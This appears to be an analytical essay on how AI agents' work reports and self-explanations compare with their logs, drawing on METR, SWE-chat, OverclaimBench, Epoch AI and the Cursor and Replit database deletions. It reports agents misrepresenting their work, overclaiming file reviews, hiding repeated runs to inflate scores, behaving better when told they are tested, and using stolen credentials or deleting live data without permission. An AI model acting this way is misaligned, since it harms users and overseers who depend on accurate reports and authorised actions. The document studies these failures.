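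Three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which they call analysis agents. An analysis agent often managed several layers of subagents, looked for patterns across the transcripts, and selected a few excerpts for the investigators to inspect. Together the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigation used roughly $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free.

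The investigators found this work difficult to check. A message or a line of reasoning often made little sense without a lot of context. The analyses were long and hard to follow, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR acknowledges that the investigators had to defer substantially to the analysis agents.

Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early version of a figure. Another reported a number of made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR calls them "confabulated" but does not explain how they arose. If the agent's instructions called for a comparison, the gap would resemble the one under "Root cause", because people who compare two things usually list some differences.

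According to METR, the model also frequently accepted the reviewed agent's view of events without question. In the case METR describes most fully, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and gave the change an inaccurate, innocuous description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not clearly state that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive, so METR considers its analysis substantially misleading.

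The investigators asked another analysis agent to review the same behaviour. It replied that the original write-up may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the agent under review had approval from the other agents and, as far as it knew, might have had approval from the repository's owner. This review was further from the investigators' own judgement than the original write-up was.

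In this case the evidence of intent was unusually good. A false description is useful mainly if someone will read and believe it, so this one, together with the stolen credentials, points fairly strongly to an aim to mislead. A write-up that makes no claim about motives omits a conclusion the record supports, though it may seem cautious.

A summariser can also repeat an agent's cover story by copying its false description of a change without checking the change itself. METR does not establish that the error occurred this way, and the agent's reasoning about having approval could have caused the same error.

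The analysis agents were sometimes reviewing runs by their own model, since at least 122 of the transcripts came from GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had also cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents lied, but the investigators noticed no specific case and had no specific evidence that either agent deliberately played down the malicious change. METR's evidence doesn't support the claim that the analysis agents were protecting the others, which would itself be a claim about motive.

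METR's investigators worried that the summaries described the agents' reasoning and deception too charitably, and that they exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The malicious change is a clear example of the overly charitable description. METR gives no comparable example of exaggeration, so that concern is better treated as a warning.

This was one investigation with one model, and it produced examples rather than an error rate. It is valuable because the investigators had access to the raw transcripts and spent enough time with the material to catch mistakes that readers of the write-ups alone would probably have missed. Better prompts improved the results somewhat. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the available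 time without AI.

### A checker that favours the agent

If a model's account of a run may be wrong, another model could check each claim against the log. In their study of coding agents' work reports, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked whether some action in the log supported each claim. They used simple matching rules where they could and a model for many of the remaining claims. They then judged 99 of the model's cases by hand without looking at its verdicts.

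| | Model found support | Model found no support |
|---|---|---|
| **Human found support** | 29 | 7 |
| **Human found no support** | 37 | 26 |

The model found support for 67 per cent of the claims and the human coder for 36 per cent. They agreed on 55 of the 99. Some agreement would occur by chance, and at these rates two coders who assigned their verdicts at random would agree on about 45. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement:

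κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

That is very low, but the direction of the disagreements matters more, because errors that favoured neither side would roughly cancel out over many claims. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model credited the agent and the human did not.

Part of the gap may reflect hard cases. In an earlier round, the coder could also choose "partial", and 77 per cent of the judgements were "partial". Without that option, the model may have counted partial support as enough where the human did not. The sample also consists of claims that the simple rules could not match to the log, so they are probably harder to judge than the claims in a typical report. But an incident investigator would want help with exactly those claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich decided not to draw conclusions from the model's verdicts on support.

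These claims were about actions and results. A lenient checker would have even less evidence for judging a claim about motive, and would probably accept all three explanations for deleting the backup folder.

The same study comes closest to measuring how often a model invents intentions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 read what agents wrote before and during their work and list the actions each agent said it intended to take. A hand check of 50 passages found that 33 of the 171 listed intentions, about one in five, were not stated in the text. The model had guessed some from the description of a fix and taken others from a plan that the agent described but did not propose to carry out. In nine of the passages, it also missed an intention that the agent had clearly stated.

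The same model, on the same task, both added intentions and missed others. These intentions were steps the agent meant to take, such as running the tests, not its reasons for taking them. The model could also read the agent's own words, which makes the task easier than inferring intent from a log without them.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to measure how often a model writing about another AI system gives it a motive the record does not support. The medical studies measure added causes and lost qualifications, and the studies of ambiguous behaviour concern people. Their findings make it likely that accounts of AI systems contain this error too, but they can't show how often it occurs.

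Researchers usually have no right answer to compare a stated motive with. Even a perfect record might not settle every detail. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at work and says they left their keycard at home. It isn't clear whether this person believes the card is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house. Several descriptions of a belief can predict the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which one is correct.

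An experiment could avoid part of this difficulty. Researchers could give an agent a purpose in its instructions, remove those instructions from the transcript, and ask a model to write up the run. They could then count how often the write-up confidently gave a different purpose, and how often it omitted the real purpose when it was plain from the agent's actions.

Such an experiment would need human writers for comparison, because people make these errors too. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used a trained classifier and found causal claims in the conclusions of 31 per cent of 81,132 research abstracts. Observational studies record what happens without intervening, so they often cannot show that one thing caused another. The journalists who gave ROME a financial motive may also have done so without a model's help.

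Whether people do better than AI depends on who they are and how much time they have. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that clinical notes written by humans contain at least one error and four omissions on average. Their AI-written notes contained about 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions each, though the two counts may define errors differently. The experts in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, who summarised medical articles for professional readers, did much better than the models. The models' summaries of the same articles had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation.

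Whether an account wrongly excuses an agent or makes it seem too calculating probably depends on what the writer has to work from. In METR's investigation, the models read long transcripts full of the agents' own justifications, and the clearest error excused an agent's behavior. The writers who retold the ROME story had two paragraphs, no transcript and a familiar plot about machines that seek power, and many of them made the agent seem more calculating than the paper did.

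## How agents' reports of their own work compare with the logs

METR's analysis agents described other agents' runs, but more often the agent that did the work writes the account itself. A developer who hands over a task may read little besides that account before accepting the result. Researchers have compared thousands of these reports with the logs. The comparison matters for intent because readers easily take a false report as a sign of dishonesty.

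### From the last tool call to the report

The model writes its report by continuing the prompt, so it can draw on the request, its plan and the tool results, but also on what finished jobs of this kind usually look like. A report on a programming job is likely to end by saying that tests passed, whether or not the agent ran any, and the basic agent loop doesn't check the report against the log before the user reads it.

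A reader can check an agent's report against the log because the harness wrote the log. In an example from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, an agent reported "All tests pass." The log contained twelve actions, and every command the agent had executed was a text search through the test files. In another report, an agent said it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, the shared copy of the code. The log contained commands that list changes, but none that send them.

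In both reports, the agent describes a result without having taken the step that would have produced it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think the agent may well have "believed" it had reached that state. The log shows whether the step took place, but it can't show what the agent believed.

### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working with coding agents on their own projects. It covers 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. Their first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

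omission = 1 − (logged actions matched by a claim ÷ all logged actions)

They also wanted to know whether a report resembles what the agent planned more than what it did. For this they reduced the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R) to sequences of six action types, such as read, write and execute. LCS(R, P) is the length of the longest series of steps that occurs in both the report and the plan in the same order, with gaps allowed. The repair index compares the report's fit with the plan and its fit with the log:

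repair = LCS(R, P) ÷ |R| − LCS(R, L) ÷ |R|

Here |R| is the number of steps in the report. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the report fits the plan better.

Suppose a user wants a program to take its time limit from a settings file. The agent plans to read the settings file, edit the program and run the tests (read, write, execute). It actually reads the settings file, reads the program, edits the program, reads it again and edits the settings file (read, read, write, read, write). It never runs the tests. Here are two reports it could write:

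| | "I checked the settings file, updated the program and ran the tests" | "I checked the settings file, updated the program and changed the settings file" |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the report | read, write, execute | read, write, write |
| Omission | 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 | 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 |
| Fit with the plan | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Fit with the log | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Repair index | +0.33 | −0.33 |

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, mean omission was 0.906, so the average report referred to about 9 per cent of the agent's actions. Most of this omission is due to the reports' brevity. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so four claims could cover at most 7 per cent of 59 actions. A sentence like "I edited all twelve files" would count as covering one edit.

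In another test, a model used only the report to list the types of action the agent had taken. It scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Reports omitted about as much whether or not the work turned out well. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

Agents' reports leave out most actions, which limits what a reader can infer from an omission. If an agent deletes a backup folder and its report doesn't mention it, concealment is only one possible explanation. The omission would be more suspicious if the report listed several trivial steps but not the deletion.

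### Do reports drift towards the plan?

Agents often depart from their plans. In the sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could recover a plan, agents abandoned 28 per cent of the planned steps on average. Abandoning steps did not predict whether a developer later had to correct the work.

The repair index was available for 2,327 sessions. Its median was exactly zero, and it was positive in 38.7 per cent of those sessions, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose with divergence, the share of planned steps that the log doesn't contain in the planned order (correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its report leans back towards it.

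Some of this correlation follows from the arithmetic. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains the plan, so any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log. The index then can't be above zero, whatever the report contains. Each planned step missing from the log can raise it by at most 1/|R|, which gives a ceiling:

repair ≤ divergence × |P| ÷ |R|

In the example, one of the three planned steps is missing, the plan and the report are the same length, and the maximum possible value is 0.33. The report with the invented test run has this value.

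Because the ceiling rises with divergence, the index would probably rise somewhat even if someone shuffled the reports among the sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences and found almost the same slope, but that control doesn't remove the ceiling. Running their analysis on shuffled reports would give a baseline. Without one, the drift is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The index is also coarse, since it can take only a few values for a report with four claims.

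### Reviews that agents present as complete

A report can leave things out and still be accurate, so counting omissions doesn't measure how often reports mislead. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured this more directly with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which agents reviewed collections of files and reported how they had scoped the review. The tasks were planning a sprint from a software team's backlog, checking mathematical proofs, auditing security, reviewing infrastructure and deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship.

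Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. Nobody broke the tools, hid files or told the agents to cheat. The files for each task fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

A program then checked which files each agent had touched. It counted a file as touched if a tool result, including a subagent's, contained at least one line from it that appears nowhere else in the collection. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of runs.

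For these incomplete runs, another model compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and gave one of three verdicts:

- Admission: the agent disclosed that it had not covered everything.
- Omission: the agent neither disclosed the gap nor explicitly claimed to have read everything. (This has nothing to do with Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's measure of the same name.)
- Overclaim: the agent explicitly claimed to have read files in full, and at least one of them was untouched.

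Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falls under omission or overclaim, and 80.4 per cent of the reports on incomplete reviews did. The models differed in how they misled:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admission | Omission | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 18% | 9% | 74% |
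| All twelve models | 774 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok-4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim, but it usually didn't mention the gap, and Claude Opus 5 admitted gaps more often. Counting only explicit false claims would make Grok-4.6 look like the most honest of these four.

None of the verdicts requires a judgement about intent. Suppose an agent writes that it read all 40 files, but the tool results contain text from only 31. That is an overclaim whether the model meant to mislead, lost count or repeated the wording of the request. This definition makes overclaiming measurable, but it also means the 80.4 per cent can't be read as a rate of lying.

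Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32 per cent for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted gaps missed 77 per cent, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

The benchmark may understate how often agents falsely claim to have read everything in full, because an agent that read only one line of each file would count as having touched every file. Among the runs that touched every file, 18 per cent read less than half of the lines. But Smyth and colleagues made the tasks larger and more scattered because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and may be much lower for a request to fix one function.

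### Errors in everyday reports

Ordinary reports also go wrong in ways other than overstating coverage. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) started from SWE-chat sessions in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. An agent might concede simply because the user is annoyed, so they also compared each claim with the session's records. They classified 339 claims and left out 56 that the records did not resolve.

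In one case, a user reported that a program was failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the agent looked again, it found that its change had no effect because each block of database commands began with a comment, which caused the routine to discard it.

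Yang and colleagues put this case in the largest of their four categories. The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because some claims belong to two:

| Category | Share | Another example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | A plugin started in a test with a stand-in for the real program. The agent reported that it should start normally, and it hung. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four to-do items to six and reported a total of 14. |
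| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A possible cause of silent audio became a definite cause in the report. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the old one. |

In the audio case, a subagent suggested that one component might not be receiving sound, but the final report stated that the component doesn't carry audio data. The qualification was lost, much as qualifications were in Du and colleagues' medical summaries. A subagent's guess about a motive could reach the user as a fact in the same way.

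These shares cover only errors that users noticed. A developer whose program still crashes will complain, but a wrong count may go unnoticed, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all errors than of noticed ones.

To estimate how common unfaithful reports are, Yang and colleagues annotated 435 work reports from a separate random sample of SWE-chat sessions. At least one unfaithful claim appeared in 162 reports (37.24 per cent), and two or more appeared in 100. The annotators counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. The annotators also did not count claims that the records could not settle, so the true share could be higher. One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels. Yang and colleagues caution that the figure describes their sample and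 is not an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

Some of the reports in this 37 per cent may be dishonest, but an error like the one about the database doesn't require dishonesty. The agent appears to have misunderstood its own code, as a programmer might. Yang and colleagues did not compare agents with human developers, so their figure does not show that agents report less accurately than people.

### Pull requests and the spread of error rates

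Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found far fewer mismatches in pull requests, which are proposals to change a project, submitted with a description for reviewers. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, they examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. The description clearly failed to match the code in 406 of them, or 1.7 per cent.

They used a score between 0 and 1:

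score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The scope term compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file-type term checks whether the changed files include the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. The task-type term checks whether the wording suits the kind of task, for example a bug fix. A pull request counted as a mismatch if it scored below 0.61.

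In a hand-labelled sample of 600, this method found 55 per cent of the clear mismatches, and 74 per cent of the mismatches it flagged were real. If those rates held for the full collection, the corrected share would be about 2.4 per cent. Missed cases therefore can't explain most of the gap between this figure and Yang and colleagues' 37 per cent.

The larger reason is that Gong and colleagues looked for a different kind of error. Their score is based on whether a description matches the changed files, not on whether the change works. The database repair would probably pass, since the agent wrote about database code and did change database code. They also counted partly accurate descriptions as accurate when calculating the 1.7 per cent, whereas Yang and colleagues counted a report as unfaithful if it contained even one unsupported claim.

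For the *AgentSWE* benchmark, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then checked the coding agents' final reports against the records. In 9 of 61 reports, the coding agent claimed a completion that its own records contradicted. The records contradicted none of the reports in which the coding agent admitted partial failure. Most of the agents built from scratch performed badly on new cases, so there were many failures to report. But a coding agent could write that it had finished without contradicting its records, even if its product later failed.

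| Material | What counts as an error | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reviews | Claiming full coverage, or not disclosing a gap | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| The same file reviews | The same | All 1,140 reviews | 54.6% |
| Everyday coding reports | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 reports | 37.2% |
| Reports on building or improving agents | A claim of completion that the records contradict | 61 reports | 14.8% |
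| Pull-request descriptions | A clear mismatch with the changed files | 23,247 pull requests | 1.7% |

Changing the denominator alone lowers the rate from 80.4 to 54.6 per cent, because the higher figure leaves out every agent that touched all the files. None of these numbers is a general error rate for agents. The most useful study for judging how far to trust a report is the one whose tasks and standard are closest to the reader's own case.

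Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly inaccurate. In 45.4 per cent, the main problem was "phantom changes", their term for described changes that the agent had not made. In 22 per cent, the description understated the changes, and 18.8 per cent contained placeholder or incomplete text. They advise reviewers to check that the pull request contains any changes at all, and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Some phantom changes may therefore be plans that an agent wrote at the start and never carried out or replaced. A reader who mistook such a plan for a report would think the agent had lied about finished work.

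Reviewers accepted 28 per cent of the clearly mismatched pull requests and 80 per cent of the others. The descriptions may have lowered the acceptance rate, but an abandoned or empty pull request would not be accepted with any description.

### When agents write up their own research

A research paper is a longer work report with more room for interpretation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Fable's did not improve performance.

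Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. When progress stalled, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest scores. Scores vary by chance, so taking the best of several runs makes even a useless method look better. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best of five runs averages about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

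According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognised the repeats would falsely raise their scores. Fable described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). The write-ups barely acknowledged earlier methods that the models had drawn on in their reasoning. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", but left out that the new methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

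In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model access, plus GPU time. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no evidence that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents began with more marketable claims, gave them up after negative results, and supplied code for reproducing every result. One reviewer did object that it was "a huge leap" for an agent to conclude that no signal from inside a model could work after testing a few and finding that they did not.

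These papers described their experiments faithfully but drew conclusions that the experiments did not support. They would pass a check that asked only whether the experiments took place, but Yang and colleagues' annotators would probably have marked some of the conclusions as unfaithful.

The agents' reports about their papers were less balanced. One automated reviewing tool was more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited these recommendations as important context in their final reports, although their own review subagents had never recommended acceptance. They did not hide those rejections, and they gave the latest verdict as "Weak Reject" in their completion reports.

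Subagents also misreported results five times. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. Five cases are few, but they suggest that an agent can correct false reports when told to look for them.

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies. It left its repeated runs out of its write-up for Epoch AI, but when Kirgis and colleagues used it to repeat one of their experiments, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The setups differed in many ways. For example, Epoch AI's task was to beat a score, which makes lucky runs useful in a way they aren't in a paper about a negative finding. Whatever the reason, how honestly a model reports its work evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

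### Why reports go wrong

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of success. An agent that reports an easy task as done has usually done it, but a tedious task takes much more effort to do than to report as done. If the grader sees only the final message, an agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims to have finished everything, and training will then favour the false claim.

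In a milder version of this explanation, training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, so nothing in training distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on harder tasks. Smyth and colleagues did not test either version, and both would lead to the same reports.

Smyth and colleagues write that OpenAI traced similar behaviour in its o3 model, which made false claims about its own actions, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 94 per cent of their incomplete reviews. The training may have helped with impossible tasks without carrying over to tedious ones.

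Agents mostly err in their own favour, which fits this explanation. All nine of the contradicted reports in *AgentSWE* claimed that the work was finished. But a model that only imitates human reports would probably err in the same direction, because people mostly write such reports about work they have finished. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare versions of one model that differ only in what the graders rewarded, and none of these studies does that.

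Another possible explanation is that the model anchors on the plan. The plan and the request are usually still in the prompt when the model writes its report, so it can reuse their descriptions of what the agent was supposed to do. This could explain the phantom changes in pull requests, and perhaps why an agent that was asked to review every file claims that it did. It doesn't explain the unmentioned repeats in Epoch AI's experiment, and the repair index is too closely tied to divergence to show how common anchoring is. A cleaner test would be to keep the log fixed, change only the plan in the prompt, and check whether the report changes.

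Agents also lose track of information during long jobs. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents first acknowledged rules about time and length and later ignored them. The researchers attribute this partly to compaction. A software fault forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times. Each time, the agent lost some of its context, yet the agents' two papers failed in similar ways.

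Delegation can cause a similar loss, because the main agent receives only a subagent's report. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six models in 1,200 further runs, requiring subagents in some and prohibiting them in others. Agents that had to delegate covered more files. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share of misleading reports rose for the Claude models and stayed near 100 per cent for the GPT models. The incomplete reviews in the two conditions may not be comparable, since delegation had removed some of the easier ones from the incomplete group.

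Lost information can't be the whole explanation, however. The GPT models misled just as often when they did all the work themselves, and Claude Opus 5, which rarely uses subagents unless asked, overclaimed in 59 per cent of its incomplete reviews in the main experiment. In many of these cases, the agent may simply have failed to check for files it hadn't read. A log doesn't show which files the agent left unopened, so the agent has to compare the full list of files with the list of those it read. If it skips this comparison, it can make a false claim without having forgotten anything.

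A false or incomplete report is deceptive only if the agent has some representation of the truth and writes the report partly to make the reader believe something else. The coverage figures and error rates aren't evidence of either condition. Epoch AI's transcripts are evidence of the first. Both models had written that the repeats would inflate their scores, so ignorance is a poor explanation for what they left out.

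The second condition is harder to establish. Fable mentioned the repeats in passing, which would be odd if it was trying to hide them. Sol didn't mention them, but work reports leave out most of what an agent does. Owen and Bye consider it unclear how far the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. Ward and colleagues' test for intent suggests asking whether the model would still leave out the repeats if the reader were certain to accept the result anyway.

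The forum writer peralice (2026) ran a small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, and calls the findings very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes reported numbers slightly different from those in its own code, and the differences mattered to what the solution did. The reports were convincing enough that peralice at first blamed the grading program for flagging honest work.

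In one test environment, peralice also added a sentence to the prompt identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this sentence, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7 per cent of runs, down from 34 per cent, while the rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed. One would expect such a drop from a model that takes account of observers, but the sentence may have worked simply as a hint to behave well. The test also measured only shortcuts, not false reports about them.

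## What an agent says when asked why it acted

Work reports mostly describe what an agent did, so when something goes badly wrong, people tend to ask the agent why it acted. Two agents that had deleted companies' databases replied with what looked like full confessions. They had done most of what they admitted to, but almost nothing beyond their own words supported the reasons they gave.

### Two deleted databases

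On 24 April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental companies. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent had been working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a mismatch in some login credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The command deleted the storage volume that held the live database.

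Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it hadn't checked, and that it had acted on its own to "fix" the mismatch. It also wrote, "I violated every principle I was given."

In the other case, from July 2025, an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was trying out the agent and had told it to change nothing without permission. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent linked this panic to database searches that had come back empty.

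| Statement | Support apart from the agent's words |
|---|---|
| **PocketOS** | |
| The agent deleted a live volume | The command, which Crane and Railway both quote |
| It used a key with far more access than the task needed | Railway's account of the key |
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | Crane's account |
| It guessed that only staging would be affected | None published |
| It wanted to fix the credential mismatch | None published |
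| **Replit** | |
| The agent deleted live data | Confirmation by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad |
| It did so during a freeze on changes | Lemkin's account, which Masad did not dispute |
| It panicked at empty search results | None published |
| Nobody could restore the database | None, and the claim was false |

In the PocketOS case, Crane writes that the agent decided to "fix" the mismatch. Railway's Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent considered deletion a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. Neither quotes a log entry or any reasoning from before the deletion, so both accounts of the motive may simply be repeating the agent's answer.

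Replit's agent offered a cause before the company had determined one. In his post confirming the deletion, which NDTV quotes, Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". The agent's word "panicked" is also weaker evidence than the panicky sentences Gemini wrote while playing Pokémon, because the agent used it only when Lemkin asked for an explanation.

Retellings made the Replit agent seem more deceptive than the record supports. SFist (2025) reports Lemkin's view that the agent fabricated reports and user data to cover up its deletion of a database, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) places his complaints about fake data and false test results before the deletion. Those fabrications are therefore poor evidence of an attempt to hide it. Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?* states that the agent denied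 deleting the database, but in the exchange Tom's Hardware describes, the agent admitted it when Lemkin asked.

### What the agents said about recovery

Both agents also made claims about whether the damage was permanent, which are easier to check than claims about motives. The Replit agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, The Register reports. According to what appears to be Replit's documentation, quoted by the technology site The Stack, a rollback also reverses database changes. Replit later attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination", SFist reports. Lemkin told Nolan that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's account.

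The PocketOS agent called deleting a volume "irreversible", which matched Railway's documentation at the time. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another customer's deletion that month, a Railway employee quoted the documentation and described such deletions as immediate and permanent. But Railway recovered PocketOS's data. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps offsite backups in case of disaster, even if a customer hasn't set up any, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

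One agent was wrong about a feature of its maker's product, and the other repeated (or happened to match) a published statement that turned out to be too pessimistic. Neither could have learned the answer by examining its own workings, since the backups were on someone else's computers. An agent's detailed description of its own failings is no reason to trust what it says about backups, even if it may make the agent seem unusually candid.

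### What happens when someone asks why

When a user asks an agent for its reasons, the harness adds the question to whatever remains of the transcript, and the model continues the text. The program keeps no record of reasons for the model to look up. A fitting answer to "why did you delete the backups?" suits the question, the visible actions and the character of a helpful assistant. The real cause of the deletion may or may not affect which answer fits.

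However, the earlier computation isn't entirely lost. In the usual language model design, the internal activity at each point in a text depends only on the text up to that point. If the harness hasn't changed the transcript, rereading it produces practically the same internal activity as when the model chose the command. Many systems save these intermediate results instead of computing them again. Information about what drove the choice may therefore still be available while the model writes its explanation. Laboratory tests are needed to show whether models use this information, because a model can give a plausible answer without it.

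An agent's action can depend partly on a random draw made outside the model. Suppose the agent with the full disk had written `rm -rf /data/`, and the model assigned a probability of 0.6 to the continuation `backup` and 0.4 to `cache`. The program that runs the model drew at random in those proportions and got `backup`. A complete explanation of why the agent deleted the backups would mention the draw, but the model is much more likely to write that the backup folder was the largest. If the draw had produced `cache`, the model could have written just as fluently that cache files are safe to delete.

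### Missing context, accusing questions and apologies

The explanation gets worse if the harness has removed the text that would have informed it, for example by dropping old reasoning or replacing a long session with a summary. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows how much a model can depend on this text. Fifteen models chose the better of two chatbot replies and gave their reasons. Wu then calmly told them that they had chosen the other reply and asked what made it stronger.

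Nine of the models almost never accepted the false statement. The other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of trials. Wu prints an example from a separate pilot, in which DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false statements. The model had dismissed a reply as unhelpful and repetitive, but after the false statement it praised the same reply as focused and clear. When Wu repeated the fifteen-model test with the reasons removed from the conversation and only the choice left, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 was an extreme case. The rise was significant in only four models, and six still caught nearly every false statement. All fifteen models are now old.

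In another test, Wu correctly told the models which reply they had chosen, but had the user press them to change it. Across the thirteen models with clean data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 per cent. Most of these models could evidently find their earlier choice in the conversation, but still abandoned it.

Lemkin asked the Replit agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent confirmed the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze. All three were true, but the question had already stated them, which made agreement the obvious continuation. The agent might have replied similarly to a false charge. The previous day, Lemkin had also had it write an apology email about other problems. If that email was still in the prompt, the model was continuing a conversation in which its character had already confessed once. Goedecke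 argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that forcing such admissions is a really bad idea.

A model that has not been accused of anything may lean towards defending itself. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models tended to stick with an earlier answer when they could see it and took it to be their own. When the researchers attributed the answer to a different model, the effect disappeared, and models changed their minds about as often with the answer visible (33.2 per cent of cases) as with it hidden (31.3 per cent). An agent that is politely asked about a deletion might therefore justify it, even if it would criticise the same deletion in another agent's transcript.

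The apologetic tone comes at least partly from training, and its strength varies between models. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. In 603 of these sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked what had led the model to its choices. Only four of the explanations blamed the texts or the setup.

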